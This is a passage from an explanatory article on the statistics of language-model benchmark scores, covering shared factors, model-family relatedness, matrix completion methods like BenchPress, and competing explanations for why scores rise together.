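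Scoring errors can add to differences between training styles. In February 2025, Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions because its software had rejected some correct MATH answers over their formatting. A model's MATH score had therefore depended partly on whether its training had taught it the expected format. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, the correction raised the average MATH score by 4.66 percentage points and moved some models more than 200 places in the overall ranking. Sha and Zhao's data probably include the correction, since their paper appeared a year later.

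### Weaker and stronger models

Sha and Zhao also sorted the 4,576 models by average score and calculated the participation ratio for overlapping groups of 500. The ratio fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They suggest that developers of the strongest models prioritize different abilities, such as reasoning, instruction following or knowledge, while models just below the top differ by small improvements of the same kind.

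The fall was even more consistent when they gave every benchmark the same variance within each group. They conclude that scores become more positively correlated as models get stronger, and that this is not simply a result of scores bunching near a maximum.

However, sorting by average score leaves the 500 models in a group from the middle of the ranking with almost the same average, so the covariances between benchmarks must be negative on average. Removing the first component similarly made most of Krakauer's correlations negative. The participation ratio depends on squared correlations, so strong negative correlations can lower it just as strong positive ones can.

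The groups at the two ends of the ranking cover a wider range of averages because very weak and very strong models are more spread out. This can make the ratio fall and then recover even if the benchmarks are related in the same way at every level. Across the whole leaderboard, the six components account for about 76%, 15%, 6%, 1%, 1% and 1% of the variance. If the first component is close to the average score and the averages are normally distributed, the ratio would be about 3.2 in the groups at either end and 2.3 in the middle. The observed minimum of 1.40 is well below 2.3, which suggests that some relationships between benchmarks change with model strength. But sorting the models by average score could account for much of the rise among the strongest models, and equalising the variances does not remove this effect.

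The participation ratio of SWE-bench Verified, calculated from results on single tasks, fell by 28% as the average pass rate of agents rose from 25% to 66%. Sha and Zhao found no trend in the ratio for the 70 tasks whose variance had stayed about the same, so the fall came at least partly from tasks that nearly every newer agent could solve. The ratio also depended on which agents were included. When they added one randomly chosen early agent to the group of late agents, it rose in 86% of trials.

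### Species and models with common ancestors

Related species are not independent cases, because they inherit many of their proportions from a common ancestor. Klingenberg describes a possible solution, Joseph Felsenstein's 1985 method of independent contrasts. This method analyses the changes along the branches of the family tree instead of the measurements of the living species.

Consider four invented bird species in two genera.

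| Species | Genus | Leg (mm) | Wing (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 1 | 11 | 19 |
| C | 2 | 20 | 30 |
| D | 2 | 21 | 29 |

Across the four species, leg and wing length correlate at 0.98. But within each genus, the species with the longer leg has the shorter wing. The strong correlation comes from a single difference between the two genera.

Felsenstein's method assumes that traits drift at random, so the expected squared difference between two species is proportional to the time since they separated. The biologist takes the difference between the two species in each genus, then the difference between the averages of the two genera, and divides each difference by its expected standard deviation. If the species in each genus separated 1 million years ago and the genera 25 million years ago, the divisors are √2 for the species and 7 for the genera, which includes a small allowance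 for the uncertainty of the two averages.

| Comparison | Leg contrast | Wing contrast |
|---|---|---|
| B minus A | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| D minus C | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Genus 2 minus genus 1 | 1.43 | 1.43 |

Four species give three independent contrasts, and the correlation across them is only 0.34. The calculation measures the contrasts from zero rather than from their mean because the order of subtraction is arbitrary. The large difference between the genera now counts as a single divergence that took place over a long time.

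AI models can also be related to one another. Many developers fine-tune an existing base model, which means training it further on new data. Others merge the weights of several models or publish a compressed copy of one. Hardy and colleagues note that a small number of base models account for many leaderboard entries. Treating these entries as independent makes results look more precise than they are and biases them towards the largest families. Sha and Zhao's collection of more than 8,400 model evaluations covers only about 700 model families.

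Survey statisticians calculate this loss of information with a formula. If N models come from families of n members each, and a share s of the variance in a score lies between families, the average score is only as precise as an average from N / (1 + (n − 1)s) independent models. For example, if 3,200 models come from 32 families of 100, and half the variance lies between families, their average score is about as precise as an average from 63 independent models.

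Independent contrasts require a family tree, and developers do not always disclose which model they started from. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) reconstructed trees from the text that models produce, treating each prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. Each model continued each of 128 unfinished lines from mathematics or programming data 32 times. Only the first four characters of each continuation were compared, because models divide text into tokens in different ways.

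They then measured similarity with a formula from population genetics. They multiplied the two models' probabilities for each continuation of each prompt, added up the products over all prompts, and scaled the total so that identical models score 1 and models with no continuations in common score 0. For example, if one model always continues a prompt with "x" and another continues it with "x" half the time and "y" the other half, their similarity on that prompt is 0.5 / √0.5, or 0.71. They used the negative logarithm of the similarity as the distance between two models and built the tree from these distances with a standard algorithm.

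Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models. For five models of the Mistral family whose ancestry was public, the reconstructed tree had the correct branches. The researchers also used the distances to predict benchmark scores. They tested each prediction on a family they had left out completely, because scores within a family can be highly correlated.

These trees could be used for independent contrasts, but the biological method fits models imperfectly. A merged model has several parents, which an ordinary tree cannot represent. Developers also improve abilities on purpose, so the assumption of random drift is doubtful. Two unrelated models may produce similar text because they learned from the same data. Grouping them as relatives would be an error in a tree of descent, although they are not fully independent either.

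Klingenberg considers relatedness a less serious problem for body measurements than for many other data, because most of their variation usually lies along one dimension. The estimated direction of change is then much the same however the species are related. When traits correlate weakly, the estimate depends heavily on the family tree used. For benchmarks, this suggests that errors in the family tree of models would barely change the direction of a strong shared factor. Smaller factors are more easily distorted, because one large family of models with unusual strengths could produce a component of its own.

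### A causal study that controls for the base model

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* proposed a causal chain of three abilities. It treats the base model as a confounder, a common cause that can make two things correlate even if neither affects the other, so it compares models only with others built on the same base.

They identified the base model of 3,360 of the leaderboard's 4,576 models from their names, architectures and sizes. They then ran a separate principal component analysis for each of the eight most common bases. For five of them, all Llama or Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the first three components covered nearly the same space, with distances of at most 0.03 between them. Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and the small Qwen2.5-0.5B were at distances of at least 0.23 from those five. The factors found on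 one leaderboard therefore depend on which base models are in the sample.

To find the order of the abilities, the researchers looked for independent sources of variation among the models built on each base. They assumed that three abilities affect the six benchmarks in the same way for every base, but that the effects of the abilities on one another can vary in strength. They then tried every matching of the sources and kept the one that best fit a chain, in which the first ability varies only because of its own source and each later ability also depends on the ones before it.

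The best fit used four base models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers excluded Qwen2-7B because the fit was better without it. The first ability in the chain most resembles scores on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The researchers interpret this ability as general capability. The second ability closely follows the IFEval score, and the third is almost identical to the MATH score.

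The first link depends on which models are included. The project page for *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* reports that when the analysis was repeated with two more base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the first factor became a contrast between general reasoning and instruction following. The link from instruction following to mathematics remained.

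The researchers also tested the second link by fine-tuning four base models on about 500 examples from IFEval. This training should raise IFEval scores, and if instruction following helps with mathematics, it should raise MATH scores too.

| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 50% | 23% | 28% |
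| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 55% | 29% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 63% | 13% | 12% |

MATH scores rose by 5 and 3 points in the two Qwen models but did not improve in the other two, even though those two gained the most on IFEval. The researchers had predicted a stronger effect in Qwen models, but the result gives little support for a link between instruction following and MATH scores in Llama. The Qwen gains may not reflect better mathematical reasoning. The researchers suggest that better instruction following helps models format answers correctly and understand what a problem asks.

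### Checking a result with different sets of models

Analysts can repeat an analysis within narrow bands of model size and release date. If the shared factor comes mainly from the gap between old and new models, it should become much weaker within a band. In Sha and Zhao's seven groups, the correlation between BBH and the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro stayed between 0.88 and 0.97, and the participation ratio of the six benchmarks ranged from 1.49 to 2.20. The overlap between those two benchmarks is therefore a much safer finding than the negative correlation between MATH and MuSR. Analysts can also include size in the statistical model, as Kearns does in the structured capabilities model. Many developers don't disclose their models' sizes, so release date is often the more practical choice.

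To check for relatedness, the analyst can run the analysis on one randomly chosen model from each family and repeat it with many different picks. A factor that appears only when all the members of a large family are in the table probably describes that family. Removing near-duplicates, as Ilić and Gignac did, is a weaker check, because two models can share a base and still have quite different scores. With only a few dozen families, the results will be imprecise because there are so few independent cases.

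The strongest models need a separate analysis, since buyers and researchers often want to compare them. Selecting them by a test outside the suite is better, because selecting by the suite's own average lowers the correlations. Even then, the first component will usually hold a smaller share of the variance than in the full table, because the models differ less in overall ability, as the waterstriders differed less in size than the turtles. An analyst should therefore compare the amount of variance outside the shared factor, as well as the first component's share. If that amount is about the same among the strongest models as in the full table, the narrower range of ability may alone explain the smaller share. If the amount is larger, or the variance falls on different benchmarks, the strongest models probably differ in ways that the full table doesn't show.

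## Tests that predict missing scores

If many benchmark scores reflect only a few independent quantities, a handful of a model's scores should predict the others. Researchers test this by hiding scores they already have, predicting them from the rest and measuring the errors. The test does not require a rule for how large an eigenvalue must be to count. It also exposes chance correlations, because they do not help predict scores left out of the analysis.

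In the invented suite of three mathematics and three coding benchmarks, one coding score predicts 46% of the variance in a mathematics score, and the five other scores together predict 72%. Adding similar benchmarks could raise this to at most 79%, because the remaining 21% is the specific part of the score. Statisticians call the predicted share R². It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the benchmark's average, and negative for worse ones.

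Much of the work on language models builds on *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto. An ordinary scaling law predicts performance from a model's size and the computing power used to train it. Ruan and colleagues instead summarised existing models by a few components of their scores on standard benchmarks, then fitted a separate equation for each other ability they wanted to predict. Their score tables were nearly complete, but most public tables have gaps because developers choose which benchmarks to report.

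In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) developed BenchPress, a method for such incomplete tables. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled only 2,604 of the 11,172 cells (23.3%).

### How matrix completion works

Matrix completion fills the empty cells of a table by assuming that a few numbers for each model and a few for each benchmark account for all the scores. BenchPress has four steps:

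1. Convert each percentage s to a logit, log(s / (100 − s)).
2. Standardise each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Find the model and benchmark numbers that best reproduce the known scores.
4. Use them to predict the missing scores, and convert the predictions back to percentages.

The logit spreads out scores that bunch together near 0% or 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors and adds 0.70 to its logit, while a rise from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41.

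In the third step, each prediction is the model's average standardised score plus a correction. The correction is the sum of two products, each a number for the model times the matching weight for the benchmark. The method starts from random values and holds the benchmark weights fixed while it finds the best numbers for the models. It then holds the model numbers fixed while it updates the weights, and repeats both steps until the values settle. A penalty on large values limits how closely the method can fit noise.

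For example, suppose a model's average is 0.8, its two numbers are 0.5 and −0.2, and the benchmark's weights are 0.6 and 0.1. The prediction is 0.8 + 0.30 − 0.02, or 1.08 standard deviations above the benchmark's mean. If that mean corresponds to 60% and the standard deviation is one logit, the predicted score is about 81%.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that two numbers largely determine a model's scores. Their main evidence is that a simpler completion method, without the separate average, made the smallest errors with two dimensions. BenchPress uses three numbers per model, counting the average. The number of dimensions that predicts best may differ from the number of abilities. Every extra dimension has to be estimated from the same few scores, so including a real but minor ability can make predictions worse.

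### How accurate BenchPress is

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and used BenchPress to predict them, with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. Predicting the benchmark's average for every model gave an error of about 10 points. They also tested BenchPress on two other collections, HELM and Every Eval Ever, where they compared it with simply predicting each benchmark's median.

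| Score matrix | Models × benchmarks | BenchPress error | Error of simple prediction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchPress | 84 × 133 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 54% |
| HELM | 83 × 207 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 30% |
| Every Eval Ever | 653 × 498 | 2.9 | 7.0 | 59% |

The prediction error on HELM is among the smallest, but so is the improvement. Most HELM scores were close to the benchmark's median, so even a crude guess did well.

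Another simple method predicts that a model will be as far above or below average on the hidden benchmark as on its known ones. Its error on the main matrix was about 8 points, compared with 4.6 for BenchPress. This improvement doesn't prove that models have a second ability. If only strong models report a benchmark, a strong model looks average on it, which distorts the model's overall average. Part of the improvement may come from correcting for this.

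The remaining error is not much larger than the noise in public scores. Repeating a test can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and running it with different software can change it by more than 5. Zeng and Papailiopoulos adapted the method of Ruan and colleagues to their matrix and found an error of 5.9 points. They still consider it the better choice for predicting a strong model's scores from those of weaker models alone.

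BenchPress correctly ranked 83.8% of pairs of models on the same benchmark and 92.1% of pairs whose true scores differed by at least five points.

To see which benchmarks are hard to predict, Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the other benchmark that correlated most closely with each one. The median of these best correlations was 0.97, but this overstates the redundancy because some pairs had only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks correlate beyond ±0.96 about 1% of the time, so the best of a hundred unrelated partners would often correlate that strongly. The lowest figures were 0.62 for a suite of safety tests and 0.68 for MRCR v1, a test of long texts. These are more informative because they remained low even after a search for the best partner.

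Hiding the benchmarks that correlated strongly with a given benchmark made BenchPress's predictions for it less accurate, but hiding all the other benchmarks in its category made no significant difference. Topic labels were a similarly poor guide to the correlations between programming tasks in BigCodeBench.

### Predicting a new model from a few scores

BenchPress used the models' scores on five benchmarks to predict their public scores, with a median error of 3.9 points. The five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, the programming contest rating Codeforces and the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1. This figure understates the error because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the benchmarks using the same scores they then predicted, and because they counted the five known scores as predictions with no error.

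A second test came closer to real use. For each of 27 models, it used scores from models released earlier, plus 1, 5 or 10 randomly chosen scores from the new model, to predict the new model's remaining scores. The median error was 9.2 points with 1 revealed score, 4.8 with 5 and 2.6 with 10. The revealed scores again counted as perfect predictions, which affects the error most for models with few scores.

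| Model | Scores in the matrix | Error with 1 revealed | With 5 | With 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |

When 10 of Grok 3 Beta's 21 scores are known, ten of its errors are zero by definition, so its median error is the smallest of the errors on the eleven predicted scores. The three models with the most scores give a better idea of accuracy, and their errors with ten known scores are 4 to 6 points.

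Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, measured R² instead of the median error. Smola set aside a tenth of the models at a time, estimated the correlations between benchmarks from the other models, and used each set-aside model's scores on five benchmarks to predict its remaining scores. The table compares five benchmarks chosen to represent the others with five chosen at random.

| Score matrix | Models × benchmarks | Cells filled | R², chosen five | R², random five |
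|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 263 × 56 | 77% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 118 × 114 | 31% | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Earlier BenchPress matrix | 83 × 49 | 34% | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Scores on five subjects were enough to predict most of a model's MMLU results. On the BenchPress matrix, however, the predictions were hardly better than using each benchmark's average. Smola attributes this to the small number of models with scores on the same benchmarks, which makes the correlations unreliable. When the five benchmarks were chosen another way, the R² calculated from the estimated correlations was 0.76, but the R² on the hidden scores was −0.09. A sparse table can therefore make benchmarks look much more redundant than they are, so predictions need testing on hidden scores.

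Smola's result conflicts with BenchPress less than it seems to. R² depends on squared errors, so a few large misses can lower it sharply, while the median error doesn't depend on how large those misses are. Many of Smola's test models also lacked scores on some of the five benchmarks, and BenchPress's own median error was 9.2 points with only one known score.

*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) applies a general-purpose model, MatrixFormer, to the same four matrices. The model fills in the missing scores without further training.

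### Agents that share a model

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) repeated the BenchPress test on 54 benchmarks for AI agents. They ran eight models, each with two harnesses (the software that lets a model use tools and act on a computer), and scored all 16 configurations on every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1.

In one test, half the scores in each row were hidden, then predicted by combining two-dimensional matrix completion with regressions on the five most useful benchmarks. The median error was 0.063, compared with 0.117 when the benchmark's average was used as the prediction.

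This 46% reduction is weaker evidence than it appears, because the table lists every model twice, once with each harness. When a model's score with one harness is hidden, its score on the same benchmark with the other harness is visible about half the time. The choice of model affected scores much more than the choice of harness, so copying the visible score might predict the hidden one well. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only one version of each model to avoid this problem. A fairer test would hide both of a model's scores on a benchmark together.

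The hardest benchmarks to predict were ResearchCodeBench (error 0.221), FinanceAgent (0.202) and the biology test LAB-Bench (0.168). The easiest was HumanEvalFix (0.004). Scores that barely vary are easy to predict, so a low error doesn't always mean that other tests contain the same information. StrongReject, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, had an error of 0.030, but its average score was 0.92, which leaves little room for variation near the top.

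A high prediction error can come from noise or from a specific ability. In ResearchCodeBench, one component accounted for 78% of the variance across 212 tasks, compared with an average of 50% within benchmarks. Configurations that do well on one of its tasks tend to do well on the others, so random noise is an unlikely explanation. The tasks may require an ability that the other benchmarks don't test, but a harness that works badly on the whole benchmark could produce the same pattern.

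### Leaving out one model at a time

Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, studied 51 models on 12 benchmarks of the visual and spatial skills that robots need. They ran their own tests to fill 159 gaps in the public scores. They then predicted each model's score on each benchmark from its scores on the other eleven. They used ridge regression, a form of regression that discourages large weights, and fitted it without the model whose score they were predicting.

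R² ranged from 0.32 for RealWorldQA, which asks questions about everyday scenes, to 0.73 for Where2Place, which asks a model to point to suitable free space. The median was about 0.47, which means the typical error was only 27% smaller than if every prediction had been the benchmark's average score. These twelve scores therefore share much less information than the MMLU subject scores do.

Where2Place has a higher R² than RealWorldQA, but its predictions have a larger error in points. Where2Place scores have a standard deviation of 19.8 points, so an R² of 0.73 still leaves an error of about 10 points. RealWorldQA scores vary much less, and their prediction error is about 7 points.

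Navasardyan and Davtyan caution that a low R² may reflect noise. For RealWorldQA, 68% of the variance between models was unpredictable, and the limited number of questions can explain little of this. With 765 questions and an average score of 68%, chance would account for less than 4% of the variance. Differences in prompts and scoring could add more noise, but measuring their effect would require repeated tests.

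When a test leaves out one model, other models from the same family stay in the data. Nine of the 51 models are different sizes of InternVL3.5, so the regression for one of them can use the scores of the other eight. Smola left out whole families in other score matrices and found that predictions were usually less accurate.

### Large errors behind a small average

Predictions can fail on the models that an evaluator most wants to understand. Suppose a developer trains an otherwise average model for coding and raises its coding scores by one standard deviation. The coding scores predicted from its mathematics scores would still be average, so each prediction would be one standard deviation too low. The median error across all models in the table would hardly change if the others were ordinary.

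Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that BenchPress cannot reliably predict scores for a model unlike any in its table. Errors varied about fortyfold between models. Predictions for new models were also worse when the table contained only the oldest third of models than when it contained the middle third. With five scores known, predictions for DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, had a median error of 7.2 points, compared with 4.8 for the typical model in that test. Its novelty may partly explain this, but BenchPress also had only 23 earlier models to learn from. Shi and colleagues cite earlier research in which predictions became much worse for models stronger than those already tested.

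An estimate of uncertainty helps identify some of these cases. BenchPress's 90% prediction intervals are about 27 points wide, although its median error is 4.6 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also trained a model to estimate the risk of error from the amount of available data and the disagreement between prediction methods. Among the fifth of predictions that it rated safest, the median error was 1.8 points.

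### Predictable scores and unnecessary benchmarks

Zeng and Papailiopoulos argue that a benchmark can still be needed even when other scores predict its result. Running it can expose a model's particular weaknesses, signs that its training data included the test questions, and trouble with unfamiliar material. For example, a model that had memorised the answers might score far above its prediction, but this would only show up if the test were run.

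Benchmark results also influence what developers try to improve. If developers stopped running a predictable benchmark, they might stop working on the ability it tests, and the benchmark's relationship with other scores could change. Nobody would notice without new results, because the predictions would still be based on older models' scores. A small prediction error is therefore not enough reason to drop a benchmark from a report.

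## Why the scores rise together: explanations and evidence from training

Benchmark scores might rise together because one ability lies behind them all, or because developers work on every subject at once. A table of existing scores looks the same in both cases, so the best evidence comes from changes in how models are trained. If a developer stopped working on mathematics while its models improved in general, their mathematics scores would still rise under the first explanation but stall under the second.

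### Ability, computing power and developers' priorities

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed the positive correlations between people's test scores to a single general ability that every test draws on to some degree. This explanation fits language models naturally, because one network produces all of a model's answers and most of its training consists of one task, predicting the next piece of text. Predicting text well takes grammar, facts and some reasoning, so a network that does it better should do better on almost any test.

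Alternatively, more computing power and data could improve many separate abilities at once. A larger training run includes more mathematics, more code and more history, and each might improve only the model's ability in that subject. Similarly, a rich diet lengthens a chicken's legs and its wings, although longer legs do not make the wings grow. If computing power accounted for 73% of the variance in every ability, any two abilities would correlate at 0.73, which is Epoch AI's median correlation for pairs of benchmarks. Among models trained with the same computing power, the abilities would not correlate at all.

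That last prediction fits existing data poorly. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro stayed at 0.88 or more in every group of models that Sha and Zhao examined, including groups of similarly sized models. After removing the trend with release date, Krakauer still found a mean correlation of 0.71 among the five benchmarks. Size and date are only rough guides to computing power, so these results don't rule the explanation out, but computing power is unlikely to be the whole cause.

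Developers' priorities could also produce the correlations. Customers want a model that can do many things, and a developer that publishes scores on seventeen benchmarks wants good numbers on all of them. A rich developer can buy training data in every subject, while a poor one falls behind in all of them. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, reports on its website that it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro this way across hundreds of areas and achieved "consistent gains in every domain". Scores from such a programme would rise together even if progress in one area never helped another.

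*Leaderboard Incentives* models this competition as a game between developers. Under current benchmarks, the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever the developers do, at least one of them could do better by changing its training while the others keep theirs the same.

### Thomson's overlapping skills

In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's correlations do not require a general ability. He generated test scores by throwing dice, let the tests share some of the dice, and obtained the pattern that Spearman had taken as evidence of a single ability. In Thomson's model, each test draws on many small, independent skills, and two tests correlate because they share some of those skills.

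Four skills and four tests are enough to show the effect. Suppose that half of all AI models have each skill, and that having one skill makes a model no more likely to have another. Each test requires three of the skills, and a model's score is the number of those three it has.

| Test | Skills required | Score of a model with A and B | Score of a model with only D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 2 | 0 |
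| 2 | A, B, D | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | A, C, D | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | B, C, D | 1 | 1 |

A skill that half the models have adds 1/4 to the variance of a score, so each test, which uses three such skills, has a variance of 3/4. Any two tests share two skills, so their covariance is 1/2 and their correlation is (1/2) / (3/4), or about 0.67. All six correlations are positive, although the skills are unrelated and no skill appears in all four tests.

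The first eigenvalue is 1 + 3 × 0.67 = 3, and the other three are 0.33 each. The first component accounts for 75% of the variance, and the participation ratio is 1.71. Both values are almost exactly those for the six benchmark totals on the Open LLM Leaderboard. A model's position on this component is the number of skills it has.

The model also works with a large pool of skills. If one test uses a random share p of the pool and another uses a random share q, they share pq of it, and their correlation is pq / √(pq), or √p × √q. A single general factor with loadings of √p and √q would produce the same correlation, so correlations fit Thomson's explanation and Spearman's equally well. In Thomson's model, the square of a test's loading is the share of the pool it uses. By the loadings that Haznitrama and colleagues found, GPQA Diamond, at 0.94, would use 88% of the pool, and Humanity's Last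 Exam, at 0.77, would use 59%.

These shares are high for tests that draw on skills at random. More plausibly, benchmarks have a common core of skills, such as reading a question, keeping track of several facts and giving an answer in the required form. Every correlation in the invented suite of mathematics and coding tests would follow if each benchmark needed 100 equally important skills, with 68 common to all six benchmarks, 11 common only to its group and 21 its own. With such a large core, Thomson's explanation differs from Spearman's mainly in treating the core as 68 skills that a developer could improve separately.

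### Abilities that help one another grow

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, the mutualism model, which resembles ecologists' models of species that benefit one another. In this model, abilities start out unrelated, but each one helps the others develop. For example, a child who reads a lot learns new words, and knowing more words makes reading easier.

With two abilities, x₁ and x₂, growth stops when

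x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + Mx₁,

where K₁ and K₂ are the levels the abilities would reach alone and M is the strength of the help. If M is 0.5 and both abilities would reach 10 alone, they reach 20 together. If the first would reach 13 alone, they reach 24 and 22, so an advantage in one ability raises both. Across many people, the two abilities correlate at 2M / (1 + M²), or 0.80, even if K₁ and K₂ are uncorrelated and vary equally. More abilities need less help from each. With six abilities, an M of only 0.145 makes every pair correlate at 0.73.

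For AI models, the growth would happen during training. A model that learns to read long arguments early on may then learn more from mathematics textbooks. The fine-tuning experiment on instruction following tested one possible link. Averaged over the four base models, training on IFEval examples raised IFEval scores by 30 points and MATH scores by less than 2. The small gain on MATH is only weak support for the idea that the two abilities help each other, or that a single ability is behind both. But with 500 examples, the models may have learned little more than how to pass IFEval, and there was almost no time for one ability to help another grow.

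### Deep and contingent worlds

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers must do completely separate work on each. Scores still rise together in this world because customers demand many abilities and developers do the work each one requires.

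The history of AI has examples that resemble each world. AlphaGo played the board game go better than any human but could do nothing else. Language models trained to predict ordinary web text soon did well at many language tasks that specialised programs had dominated.

Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent world because of Epoch AI's second component. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its Claude models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham finds stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised data, including practice environments for particular industries, because developers would have less reason to buy such data in the deep world. This evidence is still inconclusive, since practice in one industry may also improve a model's performance elsewhere.

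The other explanations fall between these two worlds. In Thomson's model, improving one skill raises scores on every test that uses it and no others. In the mutualism model, improving one ability eventually improves the rest. If more computing power improves separate abilities, a developer can improve everything with one change, as in the deep world, but better training data for one subject would not help the others.

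The difference matters for forecasts. In the contingent world, Burnham writes, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." Models could keep improving on all benchmarks only while revenue and investment grow fast enough to pay for the work.

### Equal fine-tuning before the test

If developers prepare their models for different tests, some of the differences between scores reflect that preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024) that one model family may look better than another only because its developer trained it on more data resembling the test. They propose fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data before comparing them.

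*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied this method to 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. The models came from six families and had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. The benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine, and most were multiple-choice. Each benchmark had at least 1,000 training examples separate from the test questions. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model for each benchmark, using that benchmark's training examples, and tested each of the 1,464 resulting models only on the benchmark it had trained for.

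Kendall's tau measures how similarly two benchmarks rank models. It is the share of model pairs that the benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average over all pairs of benchmarks was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after fine-tuning. If there are no ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on the order of 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

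Correlations rose most for the benchmarks that had seemed unusual. NQ-Open, a test of factual questions without answer choices, had an average tau of 0.23 with the other benchmarks before fine-tuning and 0.74 after. The tau between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Before fine-tuning, they had been no more correlated with each other than with the question-answering tests.

The score matrix also became closer to one-dimensional. The participation ratios in the table below are approximate, calculated from the published shares of the five largest components.

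| Models | Training | First component | Second component | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 61 | As released | 70% | 13% | 2.0 |
| All 61 | After equal fine-tuning | 86% | 7% | 1.3 |
| 26 Qwen models | As released | 74% | 9% | 1.8 |
| 26 Qwen models | After equal fine-tuning | 93% | 2% | 1.2 |

These results weaken the explanation based on developers' priorities, because equal preparation made the shared factor stronger. If the scores of released models rose together mainly because some developers had prepared for every test and others for none, equal preparation should have made the factor weaker. Unequal preparation seems to have hidden some of the agreement between these benchmarks. It may also explain some of the smaller factors that other studies found, such as Burnell and colleagues' separate factors for language modelling and reasoning.

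The evidence does not cover the most recent models. All 61 models were released before 2025, and several, such as GPT-2, date from before developers trained for long lists of benchmarks. None of the tests involved agentic work. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks that behaved oddly during fine-tuning, for example because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. These exclusions would be more likely to remove benchmarks whose rankings depend on something fine-tuning cannot supply.

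The results also don't show whether the models share a single ability or have many abilities that all depend on computing power. The models differ 200-fold in size, and their scores on the first component rise with the computing power used to train them. The Qwen models share a developer and differ 28-fold in size, which may be why the first component dominates so strongly among them. Twenty-four of the 61 models are instruction-tuned versions of others in the sample. Fine-tuning probably makes the two versions more alike, which removes one source of disagreement between benchmarks but reveals nothing about abilities.

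Thomson's model also fits this evidence. Fine-tuning on a benchmark's own examples could teach every model the skills used only on that benchmark, such as following its answer format. The models would then differ mainly in the skills the benchmarks share. In the invented suite, removing the benchmark-specific part of every score raises one correlation from 0.79 to 1 and the other from 0.68 to 0.86.

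Zhang and colleagues found a further link to general training by measuring perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. They used Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and Stack Exchange posts from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. For base models, rankings by perplexity before fine-tuning correlated with benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at a tau of 0.78, about as strongly as the benchmarks correlated with one another, so fine-tuning alone did not create the common ranking. For instruction-tuned models, tau was only 0.51, because instruction tuning tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text while improving their test scores.

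### Models with the same pretraining loss

Body weight measures a chicken's overall size. A comparable measure for AI models could be a quantity that base models acquire before any test-specific training and that predicts their later test scores without being derived from them. The obvious candidate is pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity after the first stage of training. In November 2026, OpenAI published this loss for 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of material from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training.

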